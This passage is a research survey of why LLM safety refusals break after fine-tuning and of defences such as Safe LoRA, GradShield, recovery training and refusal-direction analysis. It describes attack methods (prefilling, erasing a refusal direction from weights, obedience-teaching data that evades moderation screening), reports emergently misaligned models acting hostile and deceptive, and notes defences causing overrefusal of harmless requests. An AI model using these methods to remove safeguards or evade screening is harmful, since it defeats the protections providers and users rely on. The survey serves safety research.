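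The anonymous conference submission *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* attributes such differences to the similarity between the new data and the data used in safety training. Developers rarely publish their safety data, so the researchers built their own chat models from the pretrained Llama 2. They gave each model the same general training plus 1,000 or 5,000 safety examples. For some models, they chose the safety examples whose internal representations were most similar to those of the data for a later task. For others, they chose the least similar examples. After fine-tuning on that task, the models with similar safety data were up to 10.33 percentage points more harmful than those with dissimilar data.

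The proposed reason is that new training easily overwrites safety training when both cover the same narrow range of inputs. However, the largest difference found was 10.33 points, which leaves much of the harm unexplained. In the same paper, 100 closely similar examples from Alpaca, mostly requests for lists, gave Llama 2 7B Chat a harmfulness score of 56%, compared with 75% for 100 openly harmful examples. Similarity within the new data may therefore also matter.

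*Prompt templates.* Lyu and colleagues studied prompt templates, the text that surrounds a user's message, such as a system prompt telling the model to be safe. Developers normally use the same template in training and deployment. When the researchers did this with a safety prompt, maths training raised Llama 2's attack success rate from below 1% to 18%, more than training without the safety prompt did. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate rose from 0.75% to 27%. The original GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 27.25% of these requests without a safety prompt, so training in effect cancelled the prompt's protection. The model apparently learns to answer any request in the familiar template, but Lyu and colleagues say they do not understand the mechanism.

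### Learning to answer what the model used to refuse

Wang and colleagues propose that a training example's effect depends on the change in behaviour it requires. An example that answers a harmless request the model would have refused teaches the model to answer instead of refusing. Harmful fine-tuning teaches the same change on harmful requests, so training on the harmless version can also weaken refusal of harmful requests.

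The simplified model from the previous section, p = σ(s + c), with a shared tendency to refuse s and a category-specific one c, shows why initial refusals would matter. For an example that trains the model to answer, the loss and its slope are

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log(1-p), \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial s} = p$$

so the push against the shared tendency equals the probability that the model would have refused. An instruction with a 3% chance of refusal gives a push of 0.03. One with an 88% chance gives 0.88, about 30 times as much. If the refused requests share an obvious feature, though, training can partly adjust c for that feature and leave more of s intact.

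Wang and colleagues' experiments are consistent with this. They made four versions of a small harmless dataset with the same answers but different instructions, which Llama 3.1 8B initially refused 6%, 18%, 49% and 88% of the time. After training, the model's average harmfulness grades on AdvBench were 1.07, 1.62, 1.72 and 2.03 out of 5, respectively. They also compared two datasets with similar initial refusal rates. In one, a predictable surface feature triggered the refusals. Training on that dataset gave an attack success rate of 5%, compared with 69% for the other. Both experiments used a single training run per dataset, and the attack success rates were measured by phrase matching.

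This account could also connect the earlier explanations. A model is most likely to mistakenly refuse harmless requests that resemble its safety data, and learning an answer it would not have given itself requires a larger change to the model. But the ordinary Alpaca dataset contains few harmless requests that these models refuse. Llama 3.1 8B refused only 3% of a sample from the cleaned version. Wang and colleagues did not test Llama 2, so their experiments show one way harmless data can cause damage, but do not establish that this mechanism caused the damage in 2023.

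### How much of the finding survives

Safety scores vary with both the random seed used in training and the random sampling of replies during testing. When Fraser and colleagues evaluated 150 fine-tuned checkpoints, made from two open models and two datasets, sampling caused repeated tests of the same model to give different scores. One model, asked twice for an insult aimed at Asian students, rebuked the user the first time and made racist remarks the second time.

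Sampling outputs more randomly raised the average harmfulness of the fine-tuned Llama models but had no clear effect on Mistral's. Still, training on Alpaca or Dolly made the open models substantially more harmful in every case. GPT-4o mini became less harmful after the same kind of training, but OpenAI's fine-tuning log showed a safety evaluation, and the company may have added other protections, so this result is weak evidence of what the data alone would have done.

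A year later, members of the same Canadian team questioned the choice of experiments. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues argue in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) that researchers should choose training settings as a real user would, by how well the model learns its task. The usual Alpaca experiment gives no such guide, because the training did not improve Llama 2 7B Chat in two earlier studies. A user would have had little reason to keep the trained model in either one. Lyu and colleagues found no improvement on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following. Hsu, Lin and colleagues reported in *Safe LoRA* (2024) that the model's score on another test of general usefulness fell from 6.31 to 5.06 out of 10.

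Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained four newer Llama and Qwen models on tasks with checkable answers, using several LoRA settings, and tested them on 1,840 unsafe prompts. Harmfulness usually rose during the first one or two passes over the data and then fell. By the last pass, when accuracy was generally highest, both 8-billion-parameter models were about as safe as before training. Only the smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, became more harmful on average. Many studies stop training early and may therefore test a model when it is most harmful.

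Some of the largest apparent losses in safety were classifier errors. After training on multiple-choice science questions, a Qwen model often replied to unsafe prompts with a single letter, and Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, labelled many of these meaningless replies harmful. Results also depended on the test prompts. After maths training, Llama 3.1 8B looked safer than the original model on one benchmark and less safe on another. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend reporting perplexity alongside safety scores, so that readers can tell a harmful model from one that no longer writes coherent sentences.

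The original result holds up for Llama 2 Chat, on which Hsu and colleagues saw the same effect with Alpaca and Lyu and colleagues saw it with other data, but it is much weaker as a general rule. On Llama 3 8B, Hsu and colleagues found that Alpaca raised attack success by only about 3% at a learning rate a normal user might choose. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned three newer models on plain Alpaca, and the models' average AdvBench grades were between 1.00 and 1.13 out of 5, where 1 means a clear refusal. The same models averaged between 2.08 and 2.82 when trained on harmless data that Wang and colleagues had specially built. Newer models are therefore less likely to lose their refusals by accident, but harmless data can still weaken them.

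### Emergent misalignment

The models described so far became more willing to give harmful answers when asked. In 2025, Betley and colleagues described a different failure, which they called emergent misalignment. After they fine-tuned a model to write insecure code, it began to misbehave on subjects unrelated to programming. Such models may express hostility to humans, give malicious life advice and act deceptively without any jailbreak prompt, according to *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (Gulati and Raval, 2026).

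Asked about saving money, an emergently misaligned model might recommend something ruinous, whereas a model that has only lost its refusals still gives a sensible answer. Refusal benchmarks can miss this because they contain only harmful requests, so a test for emergent misalignment has to include ordinary questions and check the answers for malice. The insecure code used for training is also harmful in itself, unlike the Alpaca data, but its effect spreads surprisingly far beyond that narrow task.

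Gulati and Raval looked for the same effect in Gemma 3 4B, which accepts images. They trained it on about 1,500 examples containing racist remarks about photographs of faces, then asked it ordinary questions about other pictures and general subjects. A judge scored each reply from 0 (aligned) to 100 (severely misaligned), and they kept the worst of three replies to each question. With their standard LoRA setting, the fine-tuned model averaged 71 on questions with images and 41 on text-only questions. The original model scored about 1 on the image questions.

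The text result is better evidence of a broad change than the image result, because everyday photographs can include people and so prompt the kind of remark the model had learned. At the lowest LoRA rank they tried, the image score was 39 but the text score was 1, so a text-only test would have missed the problem. They also report that 10% harmful data is enough to cause substantial misalignment. But their score for that experiment, 39.12 ± 1.51, is identical to the score for the lowest-rank run, which used only harmful data, so one of the two may be a copying error.

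Further training on harmless examples reduced the misalignment more than steering did, but neither removed it completely. Steering shifts the model's internal activations away from the learned behaviour.

### Keeping refusals during ordinary fine-tuning

The easiest remedy comes from Lyu and colleagues' work on templates. Their "Pure Tuning, Safe Testing" method leaves the safety prompt out during training and adds it when the model is used. Compared with using the safety prompt at both stages, this cut the attack success rate against Llama 2 after maths training from 18% to 1.1%, but maths accuracy fell from 33.5% to 30.0%. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the attack success rate fell from 27% to 4.5% and accuracy hardly changed. The method also helped against harmful requests disguised as maths problems, where mixing refusals into the training data gave only partial protection.

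Safe LoRA changes the weights after training. For each layer, Hsu and colleagues subtract the weights of the pretrained model from those of its chat version. The difference V records what instruction and safety training changed. They then use V to filter the LoRA update ΔW:

$$V = W_{\text{chat}} - W_{\text{pretrained}}, \qquad C = \frac{VV^{\top}}{\lVert V\rVert_F}$$

The denominator is the overall size of V. If ΔW and CΔW point in sufficiently different directions, Safe LoRA replaces ΔW with CΔW. Otherwise, it leaves the layer alone. For example, if V = (1, 0) and the cosine similarity threshold is 0.7, an update of (3, 4) has a CΔW of (3, 0). The similarity between the two is 0.6, so Safe LoRA replaces the update. An update of (4, 3) has a CΔW of (4, 0) and a similarity of 0.8, so it stays as it is.

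Safe LoRA reduced the average harmfulness grade of Llama 2 7B Chat after Alpaca training from 2.25 to 1.09 out of 5. It also reduced the attack success rate, measured by phrase matching, from 87% to 7%, though the 2.25 average suggests that many of the successes in the 87% weren't very harmful. When the training data was harmless dialogue summaries, Safe LoRA reduced the success rate from 9.7% to 3.9% with no loss of summary quality.

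Vishnubhotla and colleagues got more mixed results when they retested the method on newer models. The table gives task accuracy, followed by the share of harmful replies, for the most accurate version of each fine-tuned model.

| Model and task | Before training | Ordinary LoRA | Safe LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, school maths | 45.9% / 5.1% | 68.5% / 6.9% | 67.8% / 3.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, science | 48.1% / 5.1% | 74.1% / 3.6% | 69.9% / 6.7% |
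| Qwen3 8B, school maths | 44.4% / 6.8% | 76.8% / 7.0% | 81.6% / 5.9% |
| Qwen3 8B, science | 23.7% / 6.8% | 77.7% / 5.7% | 75.9% / 9.7% |

Safe LoRA helped with maths on both models, but on science it made both less accurate and more harmful. A user could choose a safer version but would lose accuracy. The safest Safe LoRA version of Llama on maths gave harmful replies 2.5% of the time, but its accuracy was 49.7%, so it lost most of the gain from training.

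GradShield filters the training data instead. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GradShield*, estimate how much each example would weaken refusal before the model learns from it. Leaving aside adjustments made by the training algorithm, the score of an example x is

$$\text{score}(x) = \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(x)\cdot\nabla_\theta S$$

where ℒ is the training loss on x and S is a safety score. S measures how strongly the model prefers "I" to "Sure" as the first word of its reply to a harmful request, since "I" often begins a refusal. A training step of size η moves the weights by −η∇ℒ, which changes S by about −η times the score. A positive score therefore means that learning the example would make refusal less likely. If the two gradients were (2, −1) and (3, 1), the score would be 5, and a step of 0.01 would lower S by about 0.05.

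The provider first fine-tunes the model on all the data and tests its safety. The provider uses GradShield only if the model fails, scoring the examples, removing those with high scores and training again. Scoring takes about as much computation as one pass of training. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 dialogue summaries mixed with 100 harmful examples. The attack success rate was 98% without protection, 99% with Safe LoRA and 1% with GradShield, which did not make the summaries worse. When the added examples instead taught obedience without openly harmful content, GradShield cut the rate from 75% to 1%.

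Hu and colleagues claim in their abstract that GradShield keeps attack success below 6%, but the rate can exceed that when much of the data is harmful. With half the examples harmful, it was 26% after one round of filtering and 1% after a second. With 90% harmful, it was still 25% after two rounds. They report these results for contaminated datasets, but not how well GradShield restores refusals lost to purely harmless data such as Alpaca.

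## What safety training changes inside a model (2024)

Research from 2024 found that safety training had changed little beyond the first few tokens of a reply in the models studied. This is one possible explanation for why both jailbreak prompts and fine-tuning attacks work. It is also a reason to expect GradShield to work, even though it scores a training example only by its effect on the first word of the model's reply.

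### The first few tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared chat models with the pretrained models they came from. They measured the gap at each token with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. If P and Q are the probabilities that two models give to each possible next token v, the divergence is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_v P(v)\,\log\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

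The KL divergence is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities to tokens, and large when P puts most of its probability on tokens that are unlikely under Q. The KL penalty in RLHF limits the same quantity, averaged over replies.

Suppose the first token of a reply can only begin a refusal or an answer, and the chat model begins a refusal with probability 0.99 and the pretrained model with probability 0.01. The divergence is 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.01) + 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.99), or about 4.5 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). If the two probabilities were 0.55 and 0.50 at a later token, the divergence would be only 0.005 nats.

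The team had a GPT-3.5 Turbo model without refusals answer the 330 harmful instructions from the 2023 fine-tuning study. At each token of these answers, they compared how the chat and pretrained versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B would continue. The two versions of each model diverged much more over the first few tokens than later. The team called this pattern shallow safety alignment.

The curve alone is modest evidence, because some decline is expected in any model as a longer passage of text makes the next word easier to predict. Two tests of behaviour provide stronger evidence. In one, Qi and colleagues gave pretrained models, which have had no safety training, a fixed opening for their replies. The table shows how often the complete reply was harmful.

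| Fixed opening | Llama 2 7B, pretrained | Gemma 7B, pretrained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Gemma's chat version gave harmful replies 2.1% of the time with no fixed opening, so a fixed five-word opening prevented about as many harmful replies as safety training did. Models learn in pretraining that text that opens by declining to help seldom goes on to help. Safety training can therefore succeed by making a stock refusal phrase likely, without changing how the model continues after it. Llama 2 7B Chat began its reply to 96% of the instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

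The other test prefilled the model's response with the opening of a harmful answer. Without this prefilling, Llama 2 7B Chat complied with almost none of the instructions. It continued harmfully 42% of the time after five prefilled tokens and 57% of the time after 40.

A model can look safe and still fail this test. In a hypothetical example, a pretrained model produces the first token of a harmful answer with probability 0.6 and, given that token, the rest of the answer with probability 0.5, so the whole answer has a probability of 0.3. Safety training cuts the first probability to 0.001 but leaves the second unchanged, which lowers the total to 0.0005. If an attacker supplies the first token, the model still completes the answer with probability 0.5.

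Qi and colleagues think ordinary training methods lead to this result because nothing in them rewards a model for refusing after it has begun a harmful reply. People who write example replies do not start a harmful answer and then refuse halfway through. RLHF scores replies the model writes itself, and a model that has learned to open with a refusal rarely produces a harmful opening to penalise.

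Several attacks then look like different ways to avoid the same few opening tokens. Prefix injection instructs the model to open agreeably, and GCG searches for a suffix that makes such an opening likely. Even sampling several replies under varied settings avoids the stock refusal fairly often, and this method got Llama 2 7B Chat to answer 55% of the 330 instructions.

Fine-tuning attacks reverse safety training at the same tokens, those at the start of an answer. When the team trained Llama 2 7B Chat on 100 harmful examples, its attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two gradient steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The loss and its gradient were largest at the start of the target answers, and the model's probabilities changed most there. Six steps are enough because the attack mainly has to change a handful of tokens. Training has the largest effect where the model assigns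 the lowest probability, in this case to the first word of a compliant answer, as it also does with harmless requests that a model refuses at first.

### Recovery examples and a constrained loss

If safety training is too shallow, a developer can try to deepen it. Qi and colleagues wrote 256 examples in which a reply begins as a harmful answer, then switches to a refusal. Each time an example was drawn in training, there was a 50% chance that the harmful part was omitted; otherwise it ran up to 100 tokens. They mixed in ordinary instructions with the model's own earlier answers to preserve its other behaviour. They applied this training to the finished Llama 2 7B Chat because Meta had not published its training procedure.

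| Attack | Success rate before | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilling, 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefilling, 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG, on the 330 instructions | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| GCG, on AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied sampling, on the 330 instructions | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The retrained model lost little usefulness, and its win rate against an older OpenAI model on AlpacaEval fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. Retraining weakened GCG less than it weakened prefilling, possibly because a GCG suffix stays in the prompt and can keep influencing the reply after its opening. The model was also still vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful examples, though that attack's success rates were often lower than before.

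Their other remedy concerns fine-tuning itself, and changes the loss so that the early tokens can move only a little. For a target token at position t, let Δ be the log probability under the original chat model minus the log probability under the model in training. The new loss is

$$\sum_t \frac{2}{\beta_t}\,\log\!\left(1+e^{\beta_t\Delta_t}\right)$$

and its gradient is the ordinary one multiplied by a weight, w = 2σ(βΔ). At the start of training Δ is zero and w is 1, so learning proceeds as usual. As the token becomes more probable than it was in the original model, Δ turns negative and w shrinks. If training has raised a token's probability from 0.001 to 0.01, w is 0.02 with β = 2, and learning at that position has almost stopped. With β = 0.1, w is still 0.89. Qi and colleagues set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest.

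The results for Llama 2 7B Chat follow. The last two columns score the model on the task it was learning.

| Training data | Attack success, ordinary loss | Constrained loss | Task score, ordinary loss | Constrained loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 4.6% | | |
| Examples that teach total obedience | 79.5% | 8.1% | | |
| Harmful answers tied to a trigger phrase | 90.9% | 10.9% | | |
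| Dialogue summaries | 23.4% | 3.2% | 51.7 | 50.1 |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% | 99.1 | 98.5 |
| School maths | 3.3% | 2.0% | 41.7 | 37.4 |

The constraint reduced the gain from maths training by about a quarter, though on Gemma it did not reduce it. The experiment supports the shallow account as well as any of the others, because keeping five tokens nearly unchanged protected most refusals against attacks that rewrite the whole answer. The defence works only if whoever runs the training chooses the constrained loss. A company that fine-tunes models for customers can do so, but someone attacking a downloaded model will use the ordinary loss.

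### A direction for refusal

The same month, another team looked inside the network for whatever produces the refusal. As a model processes text, it holds a long list of numbers for each token, the token's activation, which each layer reads and adds to. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and averaged the activations for each group. The difference between the averages is a candidate refusal direction:

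$$r=\mu_{\text{harmful}}-\mu_{\text{harmless}}$$

They computed it at every layer, at each of the template tokens that stand between the user's request and the reply. From these candidates they kept the one that best removed refusals when they erased it and best caused them when they added it, with the least effect on other behaviour. To erase a direction from an activation x, one subtracts the part of x that lies along it:

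$$x' = x-\hat r\,\hat r^{\top}x$$

where r̂ is r scaled to length 1. With invented activations of only two numbers, suppose harmful requests average (4, 6) and harmless ones (1, 2). Then r is (3, 4), its length is 5, and r̂ is (0.6, 0.8). A harmful request with the activation (5, 5) has a component of 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7 along r̂. Subtracting 7 × (0.6, 0.8) leaves (0.8, −0.6), which has no component in that direction at all. Adding r to the harmless average gives (4, 6), the harmful average.

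Arditi and colleagues tried both operations on 13 chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. The unmodified models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. Erasing the direction at every layer and token sharply reduced refusals, and the models produced unsafe answers. Adding the direction made them refuse harmless requests. For example, one model refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that the information could be dangerous.

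Anyone with the weights can edit them to make the erasure permanent, which is the abliteration mentioned earlier. Doing this to a 70-billion-parameter model cost less than $5 in computing. On HarmBench, the edited Qwen models complied with 75% to 84% of requests. The edited Llama 2 models complied with 61% to 80% without Meta's default safety prompt, but only 4% to 23% with it. A user who holds the weights can leave the prompt out, so the higher figures reflect the actual risk.

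In the largest model of each family, scores on knowledge, science and maths tests changed by at most 1.5 points. Scores on the truthfulness test TruthfulQA fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points, and they had also fallen after harmful fine-tuning in 2023. Arditi and colleagues point out that the test's questions about conspiracies and stereotypes are close to subjects that models refuse to discuss.

They also examined how an adversarial suffix affects the direction in Qwen 1.8B Chat. Harmful requests normally produced a strong component along the direction, and it stayed high when a random suffix of the same length was added. The adversarial suffix reduced it to about the level of a harmless request. Eight attention heads, parts of the network that copy information between tokens, contributed most to this component. They normally took information from the harmful instruction, but took it from the adversarial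 suffix when that was present. The experiment covered only one suffix and one small model, but the later study of 40,000 suffixes is consistent with this result.

The two accounts from June 2024 are consistent with each other. Arditi and colleagues measured the refusal direction just before the reply begins, where the model computes its first word, and Qi and colleagues found that safety training had changed the first few words of the reply.

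A direction used to remove refusals can also restore them. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, extract a direction from an official chat model and add it to versions that other people have fine-tuned. On average, fine-tuned models built on Llama 3.2 1B had lost 4.9 points of safety, and adding the direction raised their safety by 8.5 points, with little change in needless refusals or general ability. In models built on Qwen3 1.7B, it raised safety above that of the official model, but needless refusals increased more and ability fell more than in the Llama models. Han and Takahashi do not claim that the method would stop an attacker who knew about it.

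### Which weights matter

A direction in the activations has to come from somewhere in the weights. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, a Princeton team with no part in the 2023 work on competing objectives, tried to find where. They scored each weight W in Llama 2 Chat by

$$I=\left|\,W\cdot\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial W}\right|$$

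which estimates how much the loss would change if the weight became zero. A weight of 0.5 with a slope of 0.02 scores 0.01. They computed the scores once on refusals of harmful requests and once on ordinary instructions, and picked out the weights that scored high on the first set but not on the second.

Setting fewer than 3% of the weights to zero removed nearly all refusals from the 7B model. Average accuracy on six standard tasks fell from 0.58 but stayed above 0.5. Wei and colleagues describe this loss as mild, but it is larger than it looks because guessing would score about 0.38. Their second method, which gives cleaner evidence, breaks each weight matrix into thousands of simple patterns, like the ones LoRA adds, and removes those that matter for refusal but not for other tasks. With fewer than 100 out of 4,096 patterns removed, accuracy was still 0.58, and the model complied with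 71% of plain requests and 97% of requests with an adversarial suffix, as measured by phrase matching.

The second set of scores proved necessary. When the team removed the weights most important for refusing, without sparing those that ordinary tasks also need, accuracy fell to about 0.35. A model has to understand a request and write a sentence to refuse it, so refusal depends heavily on general ability.

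Freezing these weights during fine-tuning reduced the damage from 10 training examples but did little to protect the model after 100. With about two thirds of the weights frozen, the most safety-relevant first, the attack success rate after training on 10 ordinary Alpaca examples fell from 53% to 23%. After 100 examples, it was 94% without freezing and 89% with it. Wei and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can build a new route around the old mechanism, and the remaining third of the weights was apparently enough to do so.

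Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, studied how the change comes about. They trained small models on an artificial language in which every request combines a task with an object, neither of which is unsafe alone. For example, a request to design a bomb is harmful, but requests to design a cycle or give the history of bombs are harmless. They then applied three kinds of safety training (supervised fine-tuning, DPO and unlearning) and ran similar tests on Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B.

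All three methods made small changes to the network's MLP layers, which transform each token's activation separately. The changes pushed unsafe inputs towards the layer's null space, the set of inputs that its weights turn into zero. For example, a layer that multiplies the first of two numbers by 1 and the second by 0 leaves (3, 0) unchanged but turns (0, 3) into (0, 0). Safe and unsafe inputs ended up in separate clusters, which the model treated differently. Jailbreak inputs had activations close to those of safe inputs, so the changes did not act on them. Most of the detailed evidence comes from the artificial language, where the team could control what counted as unsafe, and the team used the Llama tests to check it.

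### More than one direction

The title of the paper by Arditi and colleagues was stronger than their own conclusion, which called the work an existence proof. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by gradient descent instead of averaging activations. They looked for whole regions in which every direction works, meaning that adding it causes refusals and erasing it prevents them. The regions have the shape of a cone:

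$$r=\lambda_1b_1+\dots+\lambda_Nb_N,\qquad \lambda_i\ge 0$$

where the b's are perpendicular directions. With two of them, (1, 0) and (0, 1), the cone contains (0.6, 0.8) but not (−0.6, 0.8). They found such cones with up to five dimensions in every Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 model they tested, although the weakest directions in a cone became less effective as dimensions were added, more so in small models.

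The overlapping directions in a cone could still all disturb a single mechanism. Finding perpendicular directions does not rule this out, because later layers mix them, and erasing one weakened the other in those layers. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore required that erasing either direction leave the other's strength unchanged at every layer. Several directions met this requirement and still removed refusals, though each was less effective than the one before. In Gemma 2 2B, erasing four or more of them together removed refusals more effectively than erasing the averaged direction. These results are good evidence of several mechanisms, but the search trained every direction towards the same target replies, which could hide further differences or make the directions look more alike than they are.

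Different reasons for refusing also correspond to different directions inside a model. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, estimated a direction for each of 11 categories, from hate speech and crime to requests that were incomplete or beyond the model's abilities. Most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 perpendicular. Yet pushing Gemma 2 9B along any of the 11 made it refuse at least 92% of harmful requests and 93% of harmless ones. The style of refusal varied with the direction. For example, one made the model stress that it was not human, and another made it briefly express confusion.

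Erasing directions had less uniform effects. On a pool of refused requests, erasing a single category's direction stopped Gemma 2 9B from refusing in 0% to 14% of cases, while erasing a direction estimated from a mixture of all the categories did so in 81%. The 1.8% result for the general safety direction is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that erasing it made safety refusals collapse. The result for the mixture may explain why Arditi and colleagues, who drew their harmful instructions from four collections, found one direction so effective.

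Joad and colleagues then broke the activations into simpler features with a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to describe each activation using a few features at a time. A small core of features recurred across the categories, while many others appeared in only one or a few. This fits the earlier model of a shared tendency to refuse plus a smaller one for each category. An attacker who wants to remove refusals broadly can target the shared part, so the added complexity helps defenders less than it might seem to.

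### Recognising harm and refusing

Arditi and colleagues acknowledged that their direction might represent harm or danger rather than refusal. This matters for defence because a model that has stopped refusing may still register that a request is harmful. According to *Minionese* (2026), Zhao and colleagues (2025) found a harmfulness direction at the end of the user's instruction and a refusal direction at the template tokens after it. They changed each one to show that the two were separable, and found that some jailbreaks suppress the refusal while the internal sign of harm remains. Gemma 3 12B's harmfulness ratings after single-prompt training were tentative evidence of the same thing.

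*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) reports a related split between recognising harm and refusing in a multilingual model. The middle layers, where a classifier has the most trouble identifying the language, recognise harm in much the same way across languages. The change that accompanies a refusal is largest in the late layers and is nearly perpendicular to the harm direction throughout (absolute cosine at most 0.10). This would explain how a model can detect harm equally well in several languages but refuse unevenly across them.

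A low cosine is weaker evidence than it looks. An earlier analysis for *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) also found a cosine of about 0.1, which was taken as evidence that refusal depends on something separate from harm. But the test set contained many harmless requests with alarming words. In a new test that varied harm and wording independently, the model refused every harmful request, regardless of wording, and 59% of the harmless requests with alarming words. These mistaken refusals had lowered the cosine between the two directions, so the claim of a separate feature was dropped.

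The findings are compatible if refusal is a later step that normally depends on recognising harm. An attack can then break that link while leaving the recognition intact. Experiments that change one direction and measure the effect on the other, like those of Zhao and colleagues, are better evidence for this than the angle between the two directions.

### Whether shallowness can be fixed

Recovery training did well against openings of up to 40 tokens. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) tested much longer ones, taken from harmful answers that averaged over 3,500 tokens. On AdvBench, 25 tokens of a harmful answer cut most models' refusal rates from about 100% to below 10%. Claude Sonnet 4 did better at that length but refused less than 25% of the time after 100 tokens.

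With 500 tokens of the reply already written, the original Gemma 2 9B refused at most 1.3% of requests in any of four test sets, while a version with recovery training refused 47% to 61%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that recovery training only moves the point of failure further into the reply. That is fair, but it understates how well the method did, since its original version used openings of at most 100 tokens. The test also checked only the next 50 tokens for refusal phrases, so it would have missed later refusals.

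Their own method relies on the model still detecting harm after it has failed to refuse. Partway through a reply, the software inserts the template tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn. The model then often refuses, as if it were starting a new reply. With this check, Claude Sonnet 4 refused more than 95% of the time even after 500 harmful tokens. A second version generates no new text and instead applies a simple classifier to the activations at the inserted tokens. It caught nearly all harmful replies of up to 2,500 tokens, including those from a DeepSeek model that seldom refused after the tokens were inserted.

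The same measurements suggest why prompts can keep a model from refusing at the start of its reply. Activations for harmful and harmless conversations looked much alike just after the prompt and separated as the reply went on. Checking again later therefore gives the model another chance to refuse, with more information than it had at the first word. According to Zhang and colleagues, the classifier version also cut the success rate of attacks such as GCG and PAIR from over 50% to under 3%.

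Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SHALLOWDEFEND*, keep the decision to comply or refuse at the start of the reply and try to improve it. They target attacks that spread a harmful request over several innocent-looking messages. The model first writes a short assessment of what the user wants, then a one-word decision, and then its reply. Each training conversation is already known to be harmful or harmless, so reinforcement learning can reward a correct decision on the last turn without a judge.

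| Model | Safe replies, before | After | Harmless requests refused, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.9% | 90.4% | 30.0% | 54.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 46.1% | 93.4% | 15.6% | 56.8% |

The safety figures are averages over five sets of conversations, and the refusal figures are for the harder of two sets of harmless requests that sound alarming. Ma and colleagues call the drawback modest, which is hard to accept because both models refused more than half of those requests. Safety against human-written attacks was also lower than the average, at 58.5% for Llama and 75.2% for Qwen.

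Most of the safety gain came from the decision line. Without it, a model trained in the same way was less safe against human attackers than the untrained model, even though it still wrote the assessment. KL divergence between the models before and after training peaked around the decision and faded in the reply. Training had therefore kept safety concentrated in a short stretch of text, but moved that stretch to after some deliberation. Overwriting the decision could make the reply safer or less safe, so an attacker able to prefill the model's output would have an obvious target. Ma and colleagues replayed fixed attacks, which leaves open how well the method works against attackers who adapt.

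Shallowness in the original sense is therefore largely fixable on a hosted service, where the provider controls how a reply begins and can recheck it as the model generates it. People who run downloaded weights can leave out the inserted tokens, the classifier and the required decision, so in their case the protection has to be in the weights. Russinovich lists several attempts to put it there. One spreads the refusal over many tokens, and another erases refusal directions during training so that the model has to rebuild its refusals without them. A third, called ART, trains against a simulated erasure at the most damaging layer. In ART's own evaluation, variants of the erasure attack still had an escape rate of 49% to 68%.

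## Fine-tuning services and the screening of training data (2023 to 2026)

Customers of a fine-tuning service supply the training data, while the provider trains the model and keeps the weights. OpenAI's developer guide *Supervised fine-tuning* sets a minimum of 10 example conversations.

In 2023, Qi and colleagues removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals by fine-tuning it on as few as ten harmful examples. A provider that runs the training can try to stop such an attack in ways that a developer who publishes weights cannot. It can screen the data, change the training, test the finished model before releasing it, and monitor how the customer uses it. Qi and colleagues tried simple versions of the first three.

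### Screening the data

The researchers ran three moderation tools on the 100 harmful examples from their attack. OpenAI's public moderation tool flagged 17% of the instructions and 21% of the answers. Perspective and Detoxify look mainly for abusive language. Perspective flagged 4% of the instructions and 17% of the answers, and Detoxify flagged 6% of the instructions and 27% of the answers. The filter inside OpenAI's fine-tuning service let all 100 examples through.

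A GPT-4 judge with the providers' usage policies in its prompt gave all 100 examples the highest harmfulness score, so better screening was clearly possible. OpenAI's filter was blocking such datasets a few months later, by the time of *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs*.

Qi and colleagues then wrote ten examples that contained nothing harmful but taught the model to put obedience first. Neither the screening tools nor the GPT-4 judge flagged any of them. Training on them raised the harmfulness rate from 0% to 87.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0% to as much as 72.1% for Llama 2 7B Chat. The system prompt was the same before and after training, as in the test with harmful examples. A stricter threshold for harmful content would not have helped, since the examples contained none. Qi and colleagues expected attackers to go further and look for ordinary datasets that happen to weaken refusals the most.

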